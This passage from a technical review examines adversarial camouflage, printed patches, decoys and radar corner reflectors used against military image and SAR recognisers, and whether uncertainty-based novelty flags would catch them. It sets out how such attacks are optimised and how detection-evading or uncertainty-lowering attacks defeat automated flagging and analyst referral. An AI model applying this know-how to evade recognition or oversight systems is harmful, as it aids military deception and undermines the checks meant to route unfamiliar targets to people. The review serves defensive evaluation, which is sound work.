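The DUQ column may also misrepresent how well DUQ's own score detects unfamiliar images. DUQ's similarities don't sum to one, so Zeng and colleagues normalised them into probabilities before applying the threshold of 0.9. If they did this by dividing each similarity by the total, the normalised score would have the same flaw as softmax confidence. An image with similarities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.0001 would get a confidence of 0.98, though it is far from all three centres and DUQ's own score would flag it. An image with a similarity of 0.95 to one centre and 0.2 to each of the other two would get only 0.70 and be rejected. The published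 rates also cover only unfamiliar images, so they don't show how many familiar ones DUQ rejected at the threshold where it caught every unaltered house number.

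## Camouflage patterns and patches on real objects

The attacks described so far altered the image file. Someone trying to get a vehicle past a drone can rarely do that, but they can paint the vehicle, wrap it in printed film or fix a printed sheet, called a patch, to its roof. The camera then records the altered vehicle from a distance, at an angle and in light that the attacker doesn't control.

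### How distance, light and printing limit a pattern

An attack on the image file usually changes every pixel slightly, whereas paint changes only the pixels that show the painted surface but can change them a lot. In the earlier linear example, changing every pixel by 0.01 widened the gap between two classes by 5. With the same average weight difference of 0.05, a patch that changes 400 pixels (4 percent of the image) by 0.5 each would widen the gap by $400 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 10$. Results for attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255 therefore don't put an upper limit on what paint can do. But the patch calculation assumes that every pixel takes exactly the value the attacker intended, which doesn't happen outdoors.

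Distance removes fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express this as a ratio. If a patch is $s$ metres wide and has $R$ printed dots along each side, and one image pixel covers $g$ metres of ground, then

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

dots blur into each pixel along a side. Their patch was 2 metres wide with 256 dots per side, and each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so $\rho$ was about 7. However finely the printer works, the recogniser receives a patch about 36 pixels wide.

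Glare and dust also change a patch's colours. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial for the RAND Corporation on desert land in California. Sunlight glared off the Jeep being filmed, its wheels threw up dirt, and trees hid parts of it. These conditions made the Jeep harder to recognise, but they also distorted the patch.

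Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a study of vehicle detection from above, found that the more practical a pattern was to produce, the worse it performed. Shrestha and colleagues measured the colours one printer could produce and limited their patch to those. This made the patch more effective against three of the six standard segmentation networks (which label every pixel) they tested, and less effective against some other models.

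Human analysts also constrain these attacks. A garish sheet on a roof may defeat the software, but an analyst who looks at the picture may still notice it.

### Averaging over simulated views

An attacker who doesn't know the camera's position can optimise a pattern over many simulated views at once. The usual method, expectation over transformation, looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(t(x,\delta))\big],$$

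where $t$ is a randomly chosen view of the object $x$ with the pattern $\delta$ on it, and $L$ is whatever the attacker wants to reduce. In the attack that Hartnett and colleagues used, each view had a random rotation, size, position and brightness.

A pattern that has to work in every view is much weaker than one made for a single image. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated overhead images of pickup trucks, measuring the share of vehicle pixels outside the patch that the network stopped labelling as vehicle. The share was 47 percent for patches optimised for one image each and 6.5 percent for a single patch optimised over 855 images. Requiring the patches to be printable lowered these figures to 26 and 3 percent. A printable patch meant for general use therefore hid little beyond what it covered, and pictures of a patch hiding a whole vehicle may show one optimised for that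 image.

Averaging also does not keep a patch effective outside the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their printable patch for views from almost straight above. It defeated the segmentation network in 29 percent of simulated images taken within 10 degrees of vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees. Among near-vertical views, success fell from 69 percent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. Light mattered less, with success rates between 11 and 17 percent from morning to evening.

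Even within the range, a low average doesn't guarantee a low value in every view, and a drone films a vehicle for many frames. Suppose a pattern brings the uncertainty score below the threshold in 80 percent of frames. If the system refers a vehicle to an analyst when any of ten frames exceeds the threshold, and the frames are independent, the vehicle avoids referral $0.8^{10}$, or 11 percent, of the time. If the system instead uses only the most confident of the ten frames, a pattern that works in just 20 percent of frames avoids referral 89 percent of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real figures would be less extreme, but the rule for combining frames could matter as much as the score.

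### Missed, mislabelled or accepted with low uncertainty

Before a recogniser can classify a vehicle, a detector has to find it. Many detectors give each candidate box an objectness score, an estimate of the probability that the box contains any object, and discard boxes with low scores. Some detectors, such as the widely used YOLO series, find and classify objects in one network.

A pattern can make the detector miss the vehicle. The novelty flag then has no detection to assess, and no analyst sees the vehicle, however good the uncertainty score is. A pattern can also leave the vehicle detected but change its class, as in Norwegian work on patches that made a classifier label a naval vessel as civilian. The flag may still catch a mislabelled vehicle if its uncertainty is high. The pattern succeeds as an overconfidence attack only if the system assigns a class with low uncertainty.

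Published success rates often combine different outcomes. *MEC-Patch* (2026), a study of patches for visible and infrared cameras, counts an attack as successful if the detector fails to predict the correct category, which includes both missed and mislabelled vehicles. *CDUPatch* (2025) treats a car as undetected if the detector's confidence is below 0.5, but a system with a threshold of 0.25 would still report a car detected with a confidence of 0.4.

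Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, photographed a car wrapped in an adversarial pattern. Detectors missed the car in some photographs and labelled it a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase in others. In one photograph that the researchers counted as a failed attack, the detector still found the car, but its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.74. That drop would be worse than no effect for an attacker trying to avoid a novelty flag, because it moves the car closer to referral.

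The vehicle and aircraft studies in this section report the detector's confidence or figures computed from its detections. None appears to have measured an ensemble, Bayesian or evidential uncertainty score.

### Military studies of aircraft and tanks

TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, worked with the Dutch defence ministry on hiding aircraft from drones. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), the researchers digitally inserted patches into satellite and aerial photographs and optimised them to lower the highest objectness score in the image. They also tested patches of random noise for comparison, because any patch hides part of an aircraft, whatever its pattern. The table gives the detector's average precision, a measure of accuracy over all confidence thresholds, measured against its own detections on the original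 images.

| Patch width and height, relative to the box around the aircraft | Position | Noise patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | on the aircraft | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| 10 percent | on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| 20 percent | beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The smaller patch covered only 1 percent of the box, so most of its effect came from the pattern rather than the area covered. With the larger patch, noise alone did about half the damage. In one image of jet fighters, most jets with noise patches had a confidence between 0.45 and 0.78, while most with optimised patches had one between 0.01 and 0.04. These are detection failures, so the aircraft would never have been checked for novelty. Adhikari and colleagues similarly note that the system won't forward an undetected asset to the operator. They had not yet tested a printed patch on an aircraft, though they expected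 it to have a similar effect.

In a later TNO study, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) attacked a detector on visible and mid-wave infrared video from military sensors. The footage showed nine vehicles, including a T-72, a BMP-2 and a pickup, at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The attack minimised objectness by adding one faint pattern to the whole frame, with a budget of 8/255. Painting an object cannot alter the whole frame, so this attack requires access to the camera or its data stream. The results therefore show what is possible without the losses that come with applying a pattern to a real object.

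Van Lier and colleagues optimised the pattern on daytime infrared video at 1,500 metres, then applied it at seven other distances. Average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.07, while random noise of the same strength left it at 0.55. In the test they used to choose the budget, the share of vehicles detected fell from 70 to 4 percent. If a flag behind this detector referred 90 percent of the unfamiliar vehicles it received, then out of 100 unfamiliar vehicles in the scene it would refer 63 before the attack and about 4 during it. A test that scored only detected vehicles would not show this drop, because the flag would still refer 90 percent of them.

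Other defence researchers have tried to make adversarial patterns less noticeable to people. At South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, Kim, Yang and Oh (2023), in *Camouflaged Adversarial Patch Attack on Object Detector*, applied patches to images of army tanks and used military measures of camouflage quality to make them less conspicuous. They report that the patches looked more natural and had competitive attack performance against the YOLOv5 detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) instead restricts its patterns to a fixed palette of camouflage colours and tests them on image sets against four later YOLO versions. Both studies concern detection and do not address uncertainty.

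German researchers working on patterns against reconnaissance classifiers also aim to mislead the network without spoiling the camouflage for human observers. They objected that most tests use edited photographs showing the pattern head-on, and they mapped the distances and angles at which a pattern still works. The same kind of map could be used to test a novelty flag if it recorded the uncertainty score at each point instead of the class.

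### Three-dimensional camouflage on model cars

A flat patch disappears from view when the camera moves to the other side of the vehicle. Since about 2018, researchers have therefore optimised patterns for the whole surface of a simulated car, usually to prevent detection. Physical tests have mostly used toy-sized models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, covers simulated views from all sides and up to 60 degrees above the horizontal, but its real-world test used cars at 1:24 scale.

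*R-PGA* (2026) has the most informative figures on lighting. It compares six camouflages on a 1:24 model car, with about 1,200 photographs of each. Average precision on the unpainted car was about 0.91 in every light. The most effective pattern lowered it to 0.18 in normal light, 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light. Another pattern lowered it to 0.23 in normal light but only to 0.82 in low light. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model car, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a full-size one, so the test has little bearing on surveillance from the air.

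Small samples are another problem. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100 percent success rate for natural-looking patterns projected onto 3D-printed cars, but says its set of physical images is too small for a reliable precision figure.

### Field trials with full-size vehicles

Di and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such results carry over to real vehicles. They wrapped a Peugeot 307 in a pattern that had worked in simulation and on a scale model, and took 394 photographs of the car with and without it, from the ground and from a roof. The table gives the percentage of cars that three of their six detectors missed, first without and then with the pattern.

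| Setting | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.8 / 59.5 | 29.2 / 63.2 | 13.1 / 63.3 |
| Scale model | 31.6 / 19.8 | 39.7 / 47.3 | 32.8 / 62.8 |
| Real car | 3.9 / 17.0 | 4.7 / 10.5 | 0.0 / 2.5 |

The pattern raised RT-DETR's miss rate by 50 percentage points in simulation, but by only 2.5 points in the field. YOLOv5 had the largest increase in the field, at 13 points. Two of the other detectors missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the plain one. About a week passed between the two sets of photographs, so differences of a few points may come from the weather or the camera positions.

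The researchers had optimised the pattern for a different car and an older detector, then stretched and enlarged it to fit the Peugeot, leaving its windows and wheels bare. A pattern made for this car would probably have worked better. The pattern they used seemed less effective at dusk, when YOLOv5 missed 7.6 percent of wrapped cars.

In drone images, detectors labeled the wrapped car a snowboard, a bottle or a cell phone. Di and colleagues conclude that vehicles are especially vulnerable from above, where the pattern fills most of the view and few wheels or windows are visible. They base this on 26 images and give no error rate. It's also unclear how much of the effect came from the wrap, because the everyday photographs used to train the detectors include few cars from directly overhead.

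Hartnett and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about aerial views, describing their physical attacks as "entirely ineffective". They filmed their Jeep in 22 drone sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed patches in the scene. They ran four versions of a standard detector on the footage, and each patch had been optimised against one of the four. Some of their evaluation was qualitative, and none of the detectors suited the site well. The altitude alone may explain much of the result, since the patch that Shrestha and colleagues simulated had almost stopped working at half that height, though with a different camera and task.

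Shrestha and colleagues also printed their patch and photographed it on two die-cast vehicles. In the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the range of altitudes they had simulated, the patch never stopped the detector from finding the vehicle. They put the upper limit on the patch's true success rate at 13.3 percent, because at that rate 21 failures in a row would still happen one time in twenty. The success rate in simulation was 12.1 percent, which is below that limit, so the photographs don't rule it out. They estimate that distinguishing that rate from zero would take about a hundred pairs.

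Shrestha and colleagues cite other trials with conflicting results, in which one group's attack worked on real cars seen from overhead and another group found a large gap between digital and physical results. Missing controls may explain part of the disagreement. In Shrestha and colleagues' own simulations, an ordinary marking of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of the patch's raw success against detectors. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) put a printed pattern on a full-size Audi and measured the share of cars detected in plain paint but not in camouflage. That comparison excludes cars the detector would have missed anyway, but it doesn't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of any bold repainting.

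### Infrared patterns

A thermal camera records the heat a surface radiates, which depends on the surface's temperature and emissivity (how readily it radiates). According to *AdvDyn* (2026), physical conditions blur the sharp edges of a thermal pattern and make its temperature drift, so methods for visible light don't transfer directly. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) used patches with smooth shapes instead and reports a 92.6 percent success rate in physical experiments. The patches hid pedestrians from infrared detectors, and pedestrians are warmer and much smaller than trucks.

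A second sensor helps if the attacker has prepared for only one. When van Lier and colleagues applied the pattern made for daytime infrared to visible video, average precision fell by 29 percent, compared with up to 97 percent on the sensor it was made for. The pattern made for visible video lowered average precision by 7 percent on daytime infrared and 2 percent on night infrared. *CDUPatch* tested a patch about 1.2 metres square, designed for both visible and infrared sensors, on a real car. The car went undetected from various angles and distances within a limited range. Radar barely registers a printed pattern, so an attacker would have to add reflectors.

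### What patterns do to uncertainty scores

No published field test appears to have used a pattern designed to lower ensemble, Bayesian or evidential uncertainty, or to have measured whether any pattern does so. The closest evidence comes from research on defences, which found that attacks raised uncertainty. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports higher entropy in the attacked regions of an image and uses this to detect attacks, including patches. *Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)* (2023) uses a Bayesian network's uncertainty to locate patches. The attacks in such tests were meant to cause wrong labels, so, as with the landmine classifier discussed earlier, the results don't carry over to an attacker who targets the uncertainty score itself.

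The striped paint on Russian trucks in Ukraine also works in the opposite way to an overconfidence attack, by making an AI less certain. Such trucks are unlikely to be in the training data, so an AI "may not realize what it is looking at", says Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas in the Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). The paint could cause a detector to miss the truck, but if the detector does find it, a working novelty flag should refer it to a person. AI experts quoted by Chapple in *Zebra Trucks* (2026) expect any vivid pattern to stop working soon, presumably because the other side can photograph it and retrain its models. Neither report includes measurements of the paint's effect.

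In principle, an attacker could average an uncertainty score over views in the same way as an objectness score, so the lack of a field test is not evidence of safety. However, the physical results suggest that the effect would be much weaker than in the digital experiments on ensembles and evidential networks. It would probably be weakest for a moving drone and strongest for a fixed camera, because a pattern fitted to one view can have a much larger effect than one that has to work from every view.

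An attacker may also have little reason to design a pattern that makes the recogniser confident. Preventing detection defeats the flag without any knowledge of which uncertainty score it uses, and nearly all published patterns already aim to do that. The two aims conflict, because preventing detection requires the detector to have almost no confidence that anything is there, while the other aim requires the recogniser to be confident about what the object is. Running existing field photographs, such as those of the Peugeot, through an ensemble would at least show whether a pattern designed to prevent detection raises or lowers the uncertainty score when the detector still finds the car.

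## Decoys and added radar reflectors

A dummy launcher is meant to be detected and confidently recognised as a real one, whereas an adversarial pattern painted on a vehicle is usually meant to prevent detection. US military doctrine defines a decoy as an imitation "intended to deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation" (quoted in a study of decoys by Finabel (2025), a European centre for cooperation between armies).

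### When a low uncertainty score is correct

An overconfidence attack starts from an image with a high uncertainty score and searches for a small change that lowers the score. The lower score is wrong because the object is as unfamiliar as before. A decoy is a new kind of object built to show the features of a known class, such as a launcher, so there is no original image to alter and no limit on the size of a change. If the imitation is good, its image resembles the training images of real launchers. A low uncertainty score is then correct, but the label "launcher" is still false.

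Suppose a share $\pi$ of the launcher-like objects in an area are real. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the object in image $x$ is real is

$$P(\text{real}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{real}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{real}}(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{decoy}}(x)},$$

where the two densities measure how often real launchers and decoys produce such an image. If they are equal, they cancel, and the probability is just $\pi$. With three decoys for every real launcher it is 25 percent, even if the recogniser reports 99 percent confidence. The 99 percent only compares the launcher with the other classes on the list, and "dummy launcher" isn't one of them.

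This limits every novelty score computed from the image. Even the best possible OOD score, the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one, equals 1 for every image of a perfect decoy, so its AUROC is 0.5. Real decoys are imperfect, but a score can use only the imperfections that appear in the image. Suppose only one image in five is sharp enough to tell a decoy from the real target. In a random pair of one decoy image and one real image, both are too blurred 64 percent of the time, and a score can then rank them correctly only half the time. The AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68.

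Developers can add decoy images to the training data as a separate class. Where decoys and real targets look alike, the recogniser should then learn to split its probability between the two classes. The split reflects aleatoric uncertainty, since the same image can come from either object, and it can trigger a referral. This training requires examples of the decoy. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, expects a new imitation to work mainly on first exposure, before a system has trained on confirmed fakes.

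Sometimes a recogniser even assigns a disguised object the correct class. According to *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage in confirmed attacks in the Red Sea, and some of the boats carried dummies that could pass for a crew. A recogniser that labels such a boat a fishing boat is right about the hull, so there is no classification error for its uncertainty score to reflect.

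### Decoys that fooled people

The best-documented successes of decoys are against human analysts. In the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, two US Army air defence officers write that reconnaissance drones at altitude can't distinguish Ukraine's dummy Patriot batteries from real equipment. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, so decoys don't need to be as realistic. Closer study of the strike footage can expose the decoy, but by then the attacker has used the munitions and the real battery has had time to move.

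Russian officials claimed in May 2025 to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still defending itself with them. This mismatch is the officers' main evidence, and they take it as proof that the decoys work. It suggests that they do, but officials may also exaggerate on purpose or count one destroyed launcher as a whole system.

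Individual strikes are often harder to interpret. On 26 January 2026, a Russian drone hit a full-scale mock-up of an F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield. SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) notes that the Russian unit confirmed the target was a decoy, so it is unclear whether its crew ever thought the aircraft was real. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons that Russian troops had left in plain view near much better hidden real ones, a ruse that Ukrainian drone operators evidently recognized.

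Maurin, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk, also describes flying decoys, which are unarmed Russian drones made of foam or wood. Each carries a lens that strengthens its radar echo so that defenders treat it as an armed Shahed attack drone. Maurin cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes real Shaheds carrying mock air-to-air missiles, apparently to make them look like more urgent targets. Neither account distinguishes the radar software's output from the crew's decisions.

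A suspicious-looking decoy can still be useful. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*, which features Viktor Talanov, a designer of inflatable decoys that Ukraine has used, presents an operator's doubt as a weapon in itself. Against a novelty flag, such a decoy would be a physical underconfidence attack. It would get a high novelty score, the system would refer it to an analyst, and the analyst would spend time on an inflatable. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US military, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues warn that enough false detections could take up so much of analysts' time that they have to ignore the AI. However, they studied only attempts to hide a target and left decoys for future work.

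### Decoys and automated recognition

Target recognition software probably already encounters decoys on the battlefield. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Intercepted examples lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but carried enough computing power to run recognition software, and observers saw them select targets independently.

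There is no comparable evidence of a decoy fooling such software. Maurin, whose company develops decoys and would benefit from a stronger claim, writes that their effect on automated classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result".

The November 2026 reports about mannequins have the same gap. According to UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026), Russian troops placed them in false firing positions to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision, but this describes an intention. Miller (2026), covering the same story in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, says only that AI systems "could" mistake a mannequin for a soldier.

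In one US Army exercise, software labelled old vehicles on a firing range as tanks because soldiers had trained it to. The commander of the 4th Infantry Division, quoted by ExecutiveGov, said his troops had spent a week teaching the recogniser these labels, which then generated fire missions. For that recogniser, such vehicles are familiar objects, and low uncertainty about them is correct. Whether a dummy counts as unfamiliar depends on what the developers put in the training data and how they labelled it.

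A recorded strike by an autonomous drone on a decoy would not prove that the imitation had worked, because a recogniser can be confident and wrong without being deceived. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One report, describes a US recogniser that nobody had tried to deceive. It was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence implied a success rate of 90 percent. An Air Force general blamed unsuitable training data.

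Reports show that there is a market for decoys, but sales claims do not include error rates against any recogniser. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that Russia has imported inflatable aircraft, tanks and launchers worth about 110 million euros, mostly from China, and that they can imitate heat and radio emissions and deceive radar. InternetUA's *РФ закупила в Китаї надувних макетів військової техніки* (2026), which summarises a report in The Telegraph, explains that this total covers all goods under a customs code that decoy makers use, so it may include other products. Defense One (2025) lists Chinese companies that market decoys, signature simulators and radar reflectors as products to counter AI.

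No published test appears to have recorded a recogniser's uncertainty on decoys, and the result is hard to predict. The nearest benchmarks use unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones. Even large ensembles often fail on those, and a decoy should be harder because its maker deliberately copied a known class. But decoy makers have mostly tried to fool people, and networks may rely on other features. A recogniser could therefore give a high uncertainty score to a dummy that convinces an analyst and a low one to a crude dummy on familiar terrain.

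Reifschneider came closest to such a test, with cameras that watch for hostile boats approaching a port. In 420 digital attempts, a patch on the hull never made a detector label an attack boat as harmless. Patches did hide up to 29 percent of the boats, depending on the detector and the attacker's access to it. Each of these rates comes from only a few dozen images. Reifschneider then assumed, without measuring it, that a physical disguise would produce the harmless label, and asked what else could expose the boat.

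The proposed defence is to compare a boat's label with its movement measured by radar, since a disguise changes how the boat looks but not how fast it approaches. Reifschneider added simulated attacks to recorded ship tracks. A limit on approach speed flagged 94 to 95 percent of boats that were labelled as recreational craft and headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots. Attackers can still adapt by changing the boat's route as well as its appearance. An indirect route at 20 knots took longer but cut detection to 27 percent, even with a second check on the boat's overall speed. The two checks together also flagged 12.3 percent of genuine recreational craft.

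### How radar forms an image from echoes

Decoys and reflectors both matter for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), because its images consist entirely of reflections. The radar flies along a path, sends out microwave pulses and records their echoes. The delay $\tau$ of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it,

$$r=\frac{c\tau}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo that arrives after 20 microseconds comes from 3 kilometres away.

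Two objects at the same distance return their echoes at the same moment, so the radar has to use its own movement to tell them apart. As it flies past, its distance to each point on the ground changes in a slightly different way, which shifts the phase of the echo (where the wave is in its cycle when it arrives). To compute the brightness of one point, the software undoes the shifts expected for that point and adds the echoes together. Echoes from that point then line up and reinforce each other, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel. Over 1,000 pulses, aligned echoes of strength 1 add up to 1,000, while echoes with random phases add up to about 32, the square root of 1,000.

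The radar image shows how strongly each patch of ground reflects microwaves back to the radar. A smooth metal plate angled away from the radar reflects them elsewhere and looks dark. A corner where metal surfaces meet can reflect much of the energy straight back and appear as a bright dot. A tank therefore looks like a cluster of bright dots that changes with the viewing angle.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, point out that people find radar images hard to read. An attacker trying to fool radar therefore has less need to be subtle than one who paints a truck. A novelty flag is also less useful, because the analyst who receives the flagged image may not be able to tell what is wrong with it.

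### Why the attacks use a few reflectors

An attacker would need access to a radar's data to change every pixel of its image by a chosen amount, but not to place a microwave-reflecting object in the scene. Corner reflectors return an unusually strong echo for their size, and *Research on the Acoustic Scattering Characteristics of Underwater Corner Reflector Linear Arrays* describes them as cheap and widely used to deceive radar.

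Researchers usually model the attack by adding the reflectors' echoes to those of the vehicle. In simplified form, the attacked image is

$$I(q)=\Big|\,s(q)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,h(q-q_i)\Big|,$$

where $s(q)$ is the vehicle's signal at image position $q$, $m$ is the number of reflectors, $a_i$ is the strength and phase of reflector $i$, $q_i$ is its position, and $h$ is the small blurred spot that the radar produces for a single point. This leaves out shadows and waves that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle.

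The limit on the attacker is the number of reflectors, not a maximum change $\epsilon$ to each pixel. With three reflectors, the attacker controls only a handful of quantities, compared with 7,744 pixels in an 88 by 88 image. But each reflector can greatly change the pixels around it, as a patch does in a photograph.

Most earlier studies assumed that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction and can point the reflectors at it. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption and optimised over many possible angles. Four reflectors then fooled AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, 69.1 percent of the time. This white-box attack was simulated, like every other attack of this kind that they reviewed, and they found no physical demonstration against a SAR system. The 69.1 percent figure is based on the predicted class, not the uncertainty score.

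### A Bayesian network that detects reflectors

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, tested whether a Bayesian network's uncertainty can reveal added reflectors. The team, from the University of Southern California and the US Army's research laboratory, used the MSTAR dataset, which covers ten classes of military vehicle. They cut 27,000 overlapping patches from the 2,747 training images. The test set had 2,425 images.

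They trained three Bayesian networks with variational inference: AConvNet, a larger version called LConvNet, and AlexNet, an older design for photographs. The attack simulated one, two or three reflectors on the vehicle, chosen to make the network predict the wrong class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reflectors added | AConvNet | LConvNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 98.4 | 97.1 |
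| One | 47.7 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| Two | 15.5 | 15.6 | 22.2 |
| Three | 8.0 | 12.8 | 17.1 |

A single reflector made the networks wrong more than half the time. With three, AConvNet's accuracy fell below the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

For the uncertainty score, Ye and colleagues sampled the weights repeatedly and computed mutual information, which measures disagreement among the predictions. They expected it to rise under attack because an attacked image should lie in a region the network has learned little about. They compared 500 clean images with 500 attacked ones for each number of reflectors, making nine tests across the three networks. The AUROC was close to 0.9 in all nine. The score detected 66 to 86 percent of the attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and 81 to 92 percent at a rate of 20 percent.

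This is less useful when attacks are rare. If 10 images in 1,000 contain added reflectors, a flag with 10 percent false alarms sends the analyst 7 to 9 of them, along with 99 clean images. Ye and colleagues therefore also developed a map that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the answer. The top 100 pixels, just over 1 percent of the image, included 89 to 94 percent of the reflectors in the single-reflector attacks and 69 to 80 percent in the three-reflector attacks. The map would help someone who can't otherwise read the image.

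### What the detector has not faced

These tests used a label attack, which chose reflectors to make the class wrong. It ignored mutual information, so the attacker had no reason to prevent the rise in uncertainty. An adaptive attacker would choose reflectors that also keep the predictions in agreement. For an unfamiliar vehicle, the attacker only needs the predictions to agree. The experiment doesn't cover that case either, since all its vehicles belonged to the ten known classes.

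Ye and colleagues also set the threshold with examples of the attack they were testing, using 50 clean and 50 attacked images each time. A real operator won't have samples of the opponent's next attack, but this probably matters less than it seems. Their rule picks the threshold that catches the most attacked images within the permitted false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold never catches fewer attacked images, so the rule effectively picks the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms on the clean images within that rate. The small sample is a more practical problem, because if 5 of 50 clean images raise a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 21 percent.

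Ye and colleagues based their detector on Smith and Gal's dropout detector, which did no better than chance once Feng and colleagues had corrected the errors in its code. The radar study is a separate experiment and may not share those errors. Still, Bayesian networks trained with variational inference did about as badly as possible on photographs when an attacker targeted their entropy.

An attacker may be able to alter an image less by adding reflectors than by editing pixels. On photographs, attacks meant only to change the predicted label tend to lower uncertainty by accident when they push an image far past the class boundary. In the radar tests, detection stayed near 0.9 even with three reflectors, when accuracy had almost collapsed. A few bright dots may be unable to push an image that far, or the attack's objective may not have rewarded going further once the class was wrong. A test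 with reflectors chosen to lower mutual information would distinguish these explanations. No such test seems to have appeared since 2024, though the literature is scattered and one may exist.

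## Attacks made without access to the recogniser

Nearly all the results so far on lowered uncertainty come from white-box attacks, which require the recogniser's weights. An opponent in the field will usually lack those weights, but can attack without them in two ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the change on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the real one. In a query attack, the attacker submits many versions of an image to the real recogniser and learns from its outputs.

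### What a transfer attack needs

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict definition in which the attacker knows everything about one or more substitute models and sends no queries to the target. Success then depends on how similar the substitutes are to the target.

The earlier linear example shows why. Moving each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 in the helpful direction widened the gaps between the classes by 5. Suppose the attacker takes those directions from a substitute that agrees with the real recogniser on a share $a$ of the pixels. If all the weight differences have the same size, the pixels that move the wrong way cancel an equal number that move the right way, and the gaps grow by

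$$5\,(2a-1).$$

With 75 percent agreement they grow by 2.5, which is just enough to raise confidence to 0.9 in that example. With 60 percent agreement they grow by only 1, and the attacker would have to change each pixel by 0.024 instead of 0.01 to reach the same confidence. With 50 percent agreement the attack does no better than random noise. An attacker can make success more likely by using several substitutes at once, which favours directions they have in common. However, *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks, like other known attacks with limited access, come with no guarantee of success.

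Researchers who attack radar recognisers often assume they have no access to the target model. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) builds its label attacks on a substitute model because access to the target is hard to get. When Lemeire and colleagues optimised simulated reflectors against the radar network AConvNet, the same reflectors fooled AlexNet 76.9 percent of the time, which was higher than the white-box result. Reflectors optimised on other networks were less effective against a different target. These figures count only wrong labels, so they do not show whether low uncertainty also transfers.

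### What a query attack needs

A query attack doesn't need gradients. Square Attack, a common method, makes random changes to an image and keeps those that bring the output closer to the attacker's goal. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) adapted it to raise confidence without changing the label. On CIFAR-100 images that started at about 80 percent confidence, raising confidence by ten percentage points took an average of 10 queries against a ResNet-50 and 56 against a vision transformer, a newer type of network. When the transformer started at 90 percent, the attack needed 884 queries to raise its confidence to 97 percent, but only 20 to lower it by a similar amount.

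All these images showed familiar vehicles, and the recogniser would probably start with lower confidence on an unfamiliar one. The attacker also needs to see the confidence score after every change.

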